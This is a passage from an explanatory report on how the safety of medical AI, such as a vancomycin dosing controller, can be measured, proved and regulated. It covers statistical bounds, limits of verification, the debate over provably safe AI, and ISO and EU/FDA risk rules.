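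Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

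A developer's good reputation gives some assurance about its next product, but less than one might expect. If a company's last eight products all met their safety target, and nothing else is known, the same kind of calculation gives a 9 in 10 chance that the next one will and a 1 in 10 chance that it will not.

The main engineering standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing even at its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

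### How often the next incident will be new

Once incidents have happened, their pattern gives a clue to how many kinds are still to come. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all incidents.

Suppose a hospital has 400 incident reports about an AI system, and 60 kinds of incident appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next report describes a new kind of incident is 60/400, or 15 per cent.

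This works because any one of the 400 reports could have arrived last. That report would have described an incident new to the hospital only if no other report described the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 400. If the next report comes from the same process, the chance that it describes a new kind of incident should also be about 60 in 400.

If another 30 kinds appeared exactly twice, the estimate's 95 per cent interval would run from about 10 to 20 per cent. The estimate depends on how staff sort the reports. Few kinds will appear only once if staff file every wrong dose under "dosing error", but many will if they sort by drug, ward and cause.

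The 15 per cent is a share of incidents, not of patients. If the 400 reports came from 40,000 patients, 1 per cent of patients had an incident, and about 0.15 per cent of future patients, or 1 in 670, would be expected to have an incident of a new kind. "New" means that the hospital has no earlier report of that kind of incident, though the developer may have known about the hazard for years.

The estimate does not measure how serious the new incidents will be. All 60 of the rare kinds could be trivial, such as a misspelt ward name, and the next new kind could be a fatal overdose. A hospital could repeat the calculation with severe incidents only, but it would probably have too few for a useful answer. With 10 severe reports, 5 of them one of a kind, the estimate would be 50 per cent with a very wide margin of error.

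### When the counts mislead

Both methods treat cases as independent, but hospital cases often aren't. If the 30,000 cases are doses given to 300 patients, 100 doses each, and the danger depends on a lasting feature of the patient, the hospital has effectively observed only 300 independent cases. The limit is then 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than if all 30,000 were independent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor has slight doubts about independence. Their model has two parameters: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of passing all n tests is

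(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If tests are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, so that every failure leads to another, the formula reduces to 1 − x. In that case, a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many there are.

Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who sees a 5 per cent chance that results cluster in this way. As successful tests accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long run of successes can also mean that the tests are too easy or that whoever checks the results is missing failures. A hospital with 30,000 cases and no recorded harm should therefore check whether anyone was looking for harm.

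*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that a record with some failures can inspire more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because isolated failures show that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't come in clusters.

Incomplete reporting weakens the limit in a more predictable way. If staff report only a tenth of the harms they cause or see, an absence of reports limits the true rate to 30/n instead of 3/n, and the required 30,000 cases become 300,000. The share that goes unreported is usually unknown. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug side effects advises against treating the rate of voluntary reports as the rate at which side effects occur.

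Uneven reporting also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. If staff tire of reporting familiar problems and omit half of the 340 repeated incidents, the total falls to 230. The estimate then rises from 15 per cent to at least 60/230, or 26 per cent, although the system has not changed.

The hardest assumption to satisfy in medicine is that people can recognise the harm. If a patient given too little vancomycin dies of an infection, the death looks like any other death from infection. In the kidney-alert trial, 8.9 per cent of patients died within two weeks, with or without alerts. A randomised trial would need about 130 million patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one extra death per 10,000 patients against that background. The 3/n formula needs far fewer patients only because it assumes that somebody would have traced any harm to the software. *Systematic reviews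 of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long, before accepting that there was none. A two-week follow-up, for instance, would miss a loss of skill among doctors.

### After an update or a move

Past cases are evidence about the future only if the system and its surroundings stay much the same. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulated a year in which an outcome gradually became more or less common among a risk model's patients. The model still ranked patients by risk as well as before, but from the fourth month, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. The simulation is a toy example, but it shows how a system that performed well at launch can become misleading without any change to its code.

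A software update changes the system itself. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They think the only way to become confident that a repair hasn't introduced one is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Taken strictly, this means the count of patients treated without a failure restarts at zero with every update. A company that updates its software every three months and treats 2,000 patients between updates could never show that the risk of any one version is below 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent.

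Most updates don't justify discarding the old version's record. Suppose that version had 30,000 harm-free cases and the new one has 1,000. If the update didn't affect safety, the limit is 3/31,000, or about 1 in 10,000. If the old cases are irrelevant to the new version, the limit is 3/1,000, thirty times higher. Evidence that the update was harmless therefore matters more than data from the next few hundred patients. A proof can supply part of that evidence. If developers retrain the vancomycin network and verify it again with Marabou, they know that it still obeys the dose rule, but not whether it undertreats more patients than the old one did.

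Moving the software to a new hospital raises the same problem, even if the code is identical, because the patients, the laboratory, the staff and their habits may differ. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that reliability varies considerably between sites and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another. Salako and Zhao describe later methods that carry confidence over to a new setting when there is evidence that the system will do no worse there, but the hospital still has to find that evidence.

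### Combining a proof with test data

Formal analysis can find faults that testing would almost certainly miss. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026) cites NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where formal analysis found five timing faults in the control software before launch. The developers said that testing would not have found them.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine the two kinds of evidence in one formula. Let c be the confidence, from proofs and other checks, that the software has no fault that could cause a serious failure. Let q be the probability of failure per case if it does have one. The chance of getting through m cases is

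c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵐ.

The first term does not shrink as m grows, so high confidence in the design supports predictions far beyond what anyone could test. The second term covers the possibility that the confidence is misplaced, and this is where test results help. After n cases without failure, the chance of getting through m more is

[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Nobody knows q, so the cautious choice is the value that makes the result lowest. This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the general method. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90 per cent sure that there is no fault, and then takes the worst result across all probability distributions that fit those beliefs.

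The following table applies the formula after 30,000 cases without failure.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Worst-case chance that the next 30,000 cases pass | Worst-case chance that the next 300,000 cases pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

An assessor who starts at 90 per cent can therefore be 97 per cent sure about the next 30,000 cases. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this explains how aviation regulation works. Regulators initially need enough confidence for a small fleet's first few months, not for the aircraft type's whole lifetime. Experience from those months then supports a longer prediction for a larger fleet. A hospital group could introduce a dosing controller in the same way, one ward at a time.

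The result depends heavily on what "no fault" means. A checked proof might justify 99 per cent confidence that the vancomycin controller never breaks its dose rule in the patient model. Using that 99 per cent in the formula to calculate the chance that no patient comes to harm would be a serious mistake, because the controller can still undertreat an infection. For harm in general, the confidence that there is no fault is close to zero, so the top row of the table applies and the worst-case calculation gives no guarantee. The 3/n limit can still be used, but the proof doesn't lower it.

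Salako and Muhammad stress that conservative Bayesian inference is cautious only relative to a particular claim. The distribution that is worst for one prediction may not be worst for another, so an assessor has to redo the calculation for each new question. Small departures from independence can also change the answer considerably. Salako and Zhao's early results suggest that this effect is much smaller when the assessor has good grounds to think the software may have no faults, which is another reason to do the proof.

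*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* proposes a different approach, in which developers prove that the system is safe throughout a region of situations and use statistics to set an upper limit on the risk outside it. Suppose that the proof covers 95 per cent of patients, and that 3,000 patients from the other 5 per cent come to no harm. The upper limit on the risk for patients outside the region is then 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Across all patients, it is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. Without the proof, establishing the same limit would take 60,000 harm-free cases.

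This large reduction is valid only for harms that amount to breaking a rule, because the calculation counts every patient inside the proved region as safe, including any who are undertreated.

The proposal also recognises that most of the test cases will come from simulation. It therefore requires the observed failure rate and three possible errors to add up to less than the acceptable risk:

- **Sampling error**, because the tests cover only some of the possible situations.
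- **System error**, because the simulated system may behave differently from the real one.
- **Environment error**, because the simulated surroundings may differ from the real ones.

More tests reduce only the first error. Unknown unknowns most likely fall under the third, since programmers can't deliberately simulate an undiscovered interaction between two drugs. The proposal's guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of this third error. It suggests ways to estimate the error by comparing simulated and real situations, but acknowledges that it is hard to measure.

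### Detecting unfamiliar patients

A system could also detect patients who are unlike those in its training data and refer them to a doctor. A simple range check tests each input separately, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs can also flag unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as a very high white cell count with a normal temperature.

Szabó, Weltsch and Ádámné-Major (2026), in *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, tested such detectors on data from cameras and laser sensors, not on patients. One test used 215,040 computer-generated pictures of animals, showing either new species or familiar species in new surroundings. The best single method measured how far each picture was from the training examples, allowing for how much those normally vary. On average, it ranked a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one about 91 per cent of the time, where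 guessing would give 50. Adding other detectors based on the same neural network didn't help, but combining two different networks raised the figure to about 93 per cent.

Different detectors were also good at detecting different kinds of novelty, and none was good at all of them. A hospital that tested a detector on scans from a new machine would not know from that test how well it handled a new disease.

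Szabó and colleagues also provide a mathematical guarantee, but only for false alarms. For the camera pictures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most about one percentage point above the measured rate. They leave missed cases to the vehicle's other safeguards. In a hospital, missed cases are the dangerous errors, and a busy doctor is often the other safeguard against them.

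False alarms matter too, because unfamiliar patients are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of patients are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, and miss 10 unfamiliar ones. About 85 per cent of its alarms would be false, which is likely to cause alert fatigue. Many of the correctly flagged patients would also be safe despite being unusual.

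Even a perfect detector could not find every patient in danger. Let x be the inputs the system receives and z everything else about the patient. The detector calculates a score d(x), so two patients with the same x always get the same score, however much they differ in z. For example, if two vancomycin patients had the same ordinary values for all five inputs, the detector would flag neither, even if one patient's kidneys had stopped working that morning.

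Adding creatinine to the inputs would eventually distinguish these two patients, but creatinine takes time to rise after the kidneys fail. It would not distinguish patients who differ in something nobody thought to measure. It also would not help with the mistimed blood samples on the night shift, because a drug level recorded with the wrong time looks like any other drug level.

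## Whether any medical AI could be fully safe

More data, better detectors and further proofs can all lower the risk to patients, but many writers argue that nothing could bring it to zero. They give four different reasons, which people often run together:

- **Computability:** no method can check every program.
- **Models:** a proof is about a model, not a patient.
- **Completeness:** nobody can show that a list of harms is complete.
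- **Treatment:** treating a patient carries risk, and so does not treating.

Here "fully safe" means that no patient is ever harmed by what the system does or fails to do. A system could meet that standard without anyone being able to prove it, so the arguments about computability, models and completeness concern only what people can know about its safety. The argument about treatment, however, implies that some patients will be harmed.

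### Programs that no checker can judge

The computability argument goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about every program.

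Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never returning a dose above 2,000 mg. For any such property, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* and conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard.

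Rice's theorem leaves open whether the difficulty lies in confirming that a program is safe or that it is unsafe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) separates the two. It describes a hypothetical gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for admitting programs and another for refusing them, and every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

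For a rule of the form "never do this", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it breaks the rule. But no sound rulebook can certify every safe program. Consider a dosing program that gives ordinary doses while it searches the even numbers, from 4 upwards, for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it ever finds one, it gives a tenfold overdose. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and remains unproved. Testing would not settle whether the program is safe, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. More generally, a rulebook that certified every safe program would also identify every program that runs forever, which Turing proved impossible.

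A rule that requires something to happen eventually is even harder to check. If the rule is "every request eventually gets an answer", a request that has waited an hour may still get one, and a program that has answered a million requests may fail to answer the next. So watching the program may not show whether it follows the rule. Clinical rules usually have deadlines, which help because a single late answer then proves a violation.

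### An argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a similar limit by a different route. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Let x be a record of one decision (the input, the output and the rule), and let P(x) mean that the output obeys the rule. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system, once n is large enough, no statement of this form has a proof:

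P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose such a proof existed for some very large n. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found one of this form, then print the x in it. That program would need a fixed amount of code plus roughly log n symbols to write down n. This is far less than n, so the complexity of x would be below n, which contradicts what was proved.

Hasan infers from the theorem that no fixed checker can certify every rule-abiding decision of high complexity. The theorem is correct, but the inference doesn't follow, because only the claim that x is complex lacks a proof. Suppose a patient's record contains a million random digits from a sensor, the rule limits the dose to 969 mg, and the controller gives 500 mg. Perhaps nobody can prove that the record is complex, but any computer can confirm that 500 is less than 969. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision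 instead of relying on one general checker. If the inference were right, this remedy would fail too, because the program that checks those proofs is a fixed checker.

### Why a fixed network escapes

The results from Turing to Pérez-Acle are sound, but they apply to a checker that must work for every possible program, including programs with no limit on time or memory. The vancomycin network, by contrast, performs the same fixed series of calculations for each dose, with no loops, on five inputs in bounded ranges. Given enough time, Marabou's method always reaches an answer for such networks, and it reached one for this network.

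A proof can also cover unlimited treatment time. The theorem about vancomycin levels, proved by induction, is a "never" statement about a course of treatment with no end. Computability theory rules out one method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program.

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could decide whether a program running on it will ever do something a safety rule says it must never do. A self-contained program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it has not broken the rule after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will keep repeating the same steps without breaking the rule. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right would need about 2ᵐ steps for some programs, and for one kilobyte of memory that number has 2,467 digits.

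The practical solution is to build systems that people can check. Melo and colleagues propose assembling AI from operations already proved acceptable and requiring that it always stops. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it does not have to judge every program. Some operating systems already do this, admitting small extension programs only if a verifier can prove them safe.

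Such a list also excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for very simple machines, using a list of only those whose design contained no forbidden action. The list included 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A hospital that accepts only networks a solver can verify may likewise reject a larger network that would treat patients better.

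Programs that defeat a checker also seem to be rare unless somebody designs them. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden action, and running each program for 128 steps caught them all. The count excludes programs whose behaviour the simulation could not settle. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", though random programs are a poor guide to what an AI would write.

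The theorem therefore matters most for a general assistant that writes and runs its own code, especially if an attacker can influence that code. Even there, a rule check avoids the problem by testing each action when the assistant proposes it, so nobody has to predict everything the program will do. Choosing the rules remains a problem. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden action in the theorem is a specified event, not a model of harm.

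### From the model to the patient

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness*, by the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), argues that proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but the same people write both using the same model of the world. If they leave the moon out of the specification, they will probably leave it out of the program too.

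Smith gives the example of a computer that administers drugs. Its designers might model absorption as proportional to weight or to body surface area, and would ignore the patient's taste in music. Every model has to leave things out to be usable, but the drug goes into a real patient, with all the traits the model omits. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

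The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). Fetzer's argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
3. A running program is a physical process, which people can know about only through experience.

If all three are true, verification cannot achieve its purpose even in theory.

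The article caused an uproar. Ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*. They rejected its first premise, saying that their field did not promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that some of the field's leaders had. Tony Hoare, one of its founders, had written that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be worked out from its text. People often quoted Hoare without his qualification "in any given environment", as a reader pointed out to the logician Jon Barwise, who had done so himself.

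Other critics attacked the sharp division between mathematics and physical things. According to Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), one group argued that electronic circuits behave so much like the logical functions they represent that the difference hardly matters. Barwise regarded program verification as applied mathematics, with the same uncertainty as any other use of mathematics to describe the world. But he distinguished the correctness of a program from that of the whole system, which also depends on its surroundings and users. He thought users would be far harder to model than a computer.

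In a draft titled *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of AI, draws a related distinction using air traffic control. One specification might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Anyone can verify from the program's text that it meets this specification. Another might require the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on pilots, radios and engines. McCarthy thought people could prove that a program meets the second kind too, but only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

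The vancomycin proof contains both kinds of specification. The per-dose rule concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, while the limit on the drug level concerns the patient and depends on a theory of how the body handles the drug. A third specification, that the patient recovers, would require a theory of infection that nobody has.

Experience since then supports a moderate view. Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Researchers who tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, found bugs in its unverified parts, and Paulson reads the evidence as showing that verified code rarely turns out to have bugs. But Nancy Leveson, who signed the 1989 letter against Fetzer, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software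 stem from unsafe requirements", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight.

The argument about models is therefore right that a proof can't give certainty about a physical system, though the same is true of calculations about bridges. It doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. The difference between a circuit and a logical function is tiny, but a patient in intensive care can differ from a one-compartment equation enough to cause an overdose, and only measurements on patients can reveal the size of that difference.

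### A list of every harm

Even if the patient model were perfect, a proof that the system obeys its rules would establish full safety only if obeying the rules prevented every harm. Proving that would require an account of harm precise and complete enough to derive every way a treatment could hurt a patient, and medicine doesn't have one.

Smith uses a refrigerator to illustrate the difficulty. A buyer might specify its temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but would also expect it not to weigh a ton or fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. Buyers don't write these expectations down because they rely on the manufacturer's common sense, which a solver lacks.

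Standards for limiting known harms also change. In 2009, American guidelines recommended a vancomycin level of 15 to 20 mg/L just before each dose for serious infections. The 2020 revision replaced that target with the exposure range described earlier, partly because of evidence of kidney damage. The greedy controller settles at about 15.3 mg/L before each dose, so a proof that it met the 2009 target would still be valid, even though its exposure is too high by the 2020 standard.

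A developer might try to replace the list with one broad rule, such as "the patient is alive and no worse off after 90 days". This would cover unforeseen harms that appeared within 90 days. But to prove that a controller satisfies the rule, the developer would need a model that predicts the patient's condition from the doses and includes every relevant effect of the drug. An undiscovered drug interaction would be missing from the model, as it would have been from the list.

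The completeness argument shows that nobody can prove a list of harms has no gaps, though a given list may still be complete. The argument is weaker for a device that can do very little. If a controller's only output is a dose, it can hurt a patient directly only by giving too much or too little at a particular time. That list of direct harms is complete, but it doesn't help much because nobody knows the right dose for each patient. It also leaves out indirect harms, such as those that follow when a pharmacist stops checking kidney function because the controller is there. For an assistant that can write any sentence, even a list this rough would be impractically long.

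### Risk with every option

The argument about treatment would hold even if every proof were perfect and every harm were known. Its premises are that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm, and that full safety requires no harm at all. If both are true, no policy can be fully safe.

Imagine 100 patients with a bloodstream infection whose readings are identical, and a controller that can choose between two doses. The figures are invented.

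| Number of patients | Result of the lower dose | Result of the higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Recovery | Recovery |
| 8 | Death from infection | Recovery |
| 4 | Recovery | Kidney damage |
| 3 | Death from infection | Death from infection |

The lower dose leads to 11 bad outcomes and the higher dose to 7. The controller cannot tell the patients apart, so its best option is to give everyone the higher dose. Giving no drug would be far worse. If a new blood test could identify the four patients with vulnerable kidneys, the number of bad outcomes would fall to 3. No choice of dose could prevent those three. Likewise, in the sepsis model, about one patient in eight dies even under the best possible policy.

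Whether this makes the controller unsafe depends on what counts as harm. Most people would say that the infection, not the controller, killed the last three patients. Under a looser definition, a system is fully safe if it always chooses the least harmful option given the information it has. The controller that gives everyone the higher dose is fully safe by that definition, even though it damages four patients' kidneys. But nobody could prove this without knowing the probabilities in the table, which have to come from patients.

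The argument also doesn't apply to every medical task. When an agent records which lung has collapsed, there is a right answer, and recording it correctly harms nobody. Errors in this kind of work are avoidable, unlike some deaths from treatment, so the risks of treatment don't excuse them.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

The same arguments appear in a wider debate about whether proofs could make very powerful AI safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proofs could. Under their plan, people would specify requirements, and an AI would have to prove that each action it recommends meets them. Nobody would have to understand how the AI works, because a simple program could check the proof. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. Their plan relies on the claim that physical, digital and social systems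 "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of methods with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification rather than an absolute assurance. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The vancomycin work is a small example, in which the world model is the equation for the drug level, the specification is the ceiling, and Marabou and Rocq serve as the verifier.

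At the other extreme, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that proving a general AI safe would be impossible even if someone managed to build a safe one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. For medical AI, revisions to pharmacology are a bigger concern because they are much more frequent.

Critics of provable safety mainly dispute the claim about precise models. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered internal faults in the program, not the landing. Proving that a substance is harmless to people would require a model of the human body, whereas a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Critics also ask how a buyer could confirm that a machine is the one the proof describes.

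Defenders answer the computability objection as Melo and colleagues do, by arguing that engineers can design systems to be provable and so don't need a method that works for every program. They also deny that a proof requires a full simulation. For example, one can use conservation of energy to bound how far a weight on a spring can travel without calculating its path. The vancomycin induction likewise bounds all future drug levels without calculating them. Defenders also compare AI to bridges. Engineers design bridges by following rules that work within known limits, without simulating every atom, and a computer could prove that a design follows those rules.

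The comparison with bridges is less helpful in medicine, where a proof needs a much more accurate model than a bridge design does. Manufacturers can make steel to a standard, but patients vary. An engineer who is unsure about a load can also make the bridge twice as strong, which mostly costs money, whereas extra caution with vancomycin can leave an infection untreated.

Part of the dispute is about how much to prove, and defenders have a better case than critics on narrow claims but a weaker one on broad claims. It may be possible to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed viruses, but proving that it cannot make anything harmful would require an understanding of biology that nobody has. Likewise, it may be possible to prove that the drug level never exceeds the ceiling, but proving that the controller never harms the patient would also require knowledge that nobody has.

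### "Not fully safe" and "not safe enough"

The four arguments apply differently to a narrow dosing device and to a general assistant that reads records, gives advice and acts through software.

| Argument | Dosing device | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Does not apply to a small fixed network | Applies if it writes and runs its own programs, though rule checks can limit what they do |
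| Models | Applies, but a hospital can measure many of the differences | Applies strongly, because the model would have to include the people who act on its answers |
| Completeness | Applies, although the device has few ways to act | Applies strongly, because it can write almost anything |
| Treatment | Applies to every dose | Applies to treatment advice, but not to most record-keeping |

Nobody can prove either kind of system fully safe, and any system that chooses treatments will have some bad outcomes. The same is true of every drug, surgeon and hospital, so this can't be a reason to prefer one option over another. Smith pointed out that people are never provably correct either. Patients want a doctor who is reliable and uses good judgment, and Smith thought that programs should also earn trust mainly through experience in real use.

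Whether a system is safe enough depends on its risk and on the alternatives. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a controller without safeguards injured 80 patients, and one with a dose limit injured 50. Neither is fully safe. If doctors working without a controller would injure 100, both controllers are improvements. If the doctors would injure 40, a hospital that cares only about injuries should use neither. None of the four arguments helps determine which case applies, because that requires figures from real patients.

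People can also misuse the arguments to excuse risks they could remove. A manufacturer might truthfully say that no treatment is free of risk, when the risk in question comes from a missing rule. For example, the vancomycin specification doesn't protect against underdosing because nobody wrote a rule against it, and neither computability theory nor biology prevents someone from adding one.

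## Judging the remaining risk and finding what was missed

A manufacturer has to decide whether a medical AI is safe enough before anyone has data from routine use, and later check whether that decision was right. The usual procedure comes from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. According to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*, the standard defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a device can harm some patients and still count as safe.

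### From hazards to a decision

For the vancomycin controller, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then lists the known and foreseeable hazards, such as overdose, underdose and a wrong blood result.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm from each hazard.
3. It compares each risk with acceptance criteria that it wrote down beforehand.
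4. It reduces the risks that are too high. Safer design comes first, such as a network that cannot return a dose above the limit. Protective measures such as alarms come next, and warnings and training come last.
5. It judges each residual risk. If one is still too high, the manufacturer can ask whether the benefit outweighs it. It also looks for new risks that its own measures have created.
6. It weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the device.
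7. After release, it collects information from real use and repeats the earlier steps if necessary.

A proof provides evidence for step 4, but neither the proof nor the standard determines how much risk is acceptable. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but lets them choose the level, so two companies could follow the procedure correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same controller.

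The overall judgment is a separate step because small risks add up, as the British standards body BSI explains in *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*. Suppose a device has 20 independent hazards, each of which seriously injures 1 patient in 2,000, and the company accepts any single risk below 1 in 1,000. Each hazard is acceptable on its own, but together they seriously injure about 1 patient in 100.

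The list in step 1 leaves out hazards that nobody foresaw. Methods such as STPA make the list longer, but information collected after release is the main way to find the hazards still missing from it.

### Guidance for machine learning

In June, ISO (2026) added guidance on machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, which follows the steps of ISO 14971 and adds no new requirements. Its final draft, CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), states that unforeseen failures can happen even when developers follow best practice. It also states that manufacturers should include in the overall residual risk "silent" failures, in which the device goes wrong without alerting the user. An example would be a vancomycin dose too small to treat the infection.

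When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the draft advises judging the risk by severity alone. This is cautious, but it cannot rank two hazards that could both kill. It also does not help with an unknown hazard, because its severity is also unknown.

The draft is more useful on what happens after release. If a device needs monitoring to stay safe, the manufacturer has to plan which data to collect. If it may need retraining, the plan should say what would trigger that and how to go back to an earlier version. The manufacturer can rehearse going back in a simulation, and should check that the old version brings no new risks. The draft also lists instructions for keeping up users' skills, which might have helped the Polish endoscopists, but it classes them as information for users, the weakest kind of measure.

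The testing organisation NSF likes how the guidance fits into existing procedures. But NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) criticises the guidance for naming problems without giving ways to measure them. For example, manufacturers following the guidance should watch for drift in performance, but it gives no method for choosing the threshold.

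### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter than ISO 14971 in one respect. It requires manufacturers to reduce every risk "as far as possible", even one that is already low, as the software company Scilife explains in its glossary. The reduction must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Without that condition, the rule could harm patients. For example, lowering the vancomycin ceiling from 40 to 25 mg/L would reduce the risk of overdose but hold the illustrative patient's exposure just below the minimum target.

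Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires a similar process for high-risk AI. Providers have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, judge each residual risk and the overall residual risk acceptable, and use monitoring data to look for further risks. Unlike ISO 14971, Article 9 explicitly covers risks to fundamental rights. It does not apply to medical devices yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk AI in such products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one had been published.

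The rules might change again before then. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that reforming the device regulations could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote in December on simplifying those regulations.

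The US FDA's main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A narrower guidance on software updates, final since December 2024, lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in its original application and make them later without applying again, but this only helps with changes the manufacturer can foresee.

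### A safety case for the vancomycin controller

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

AMLAS, which Festor and colleagues used on the AI Clinician, is a method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It is meant to link each hazard of the whole system to a requirement on the component, and each requirement to evidence. Festor and colleagues call their use of it "necessary but not sufficient".

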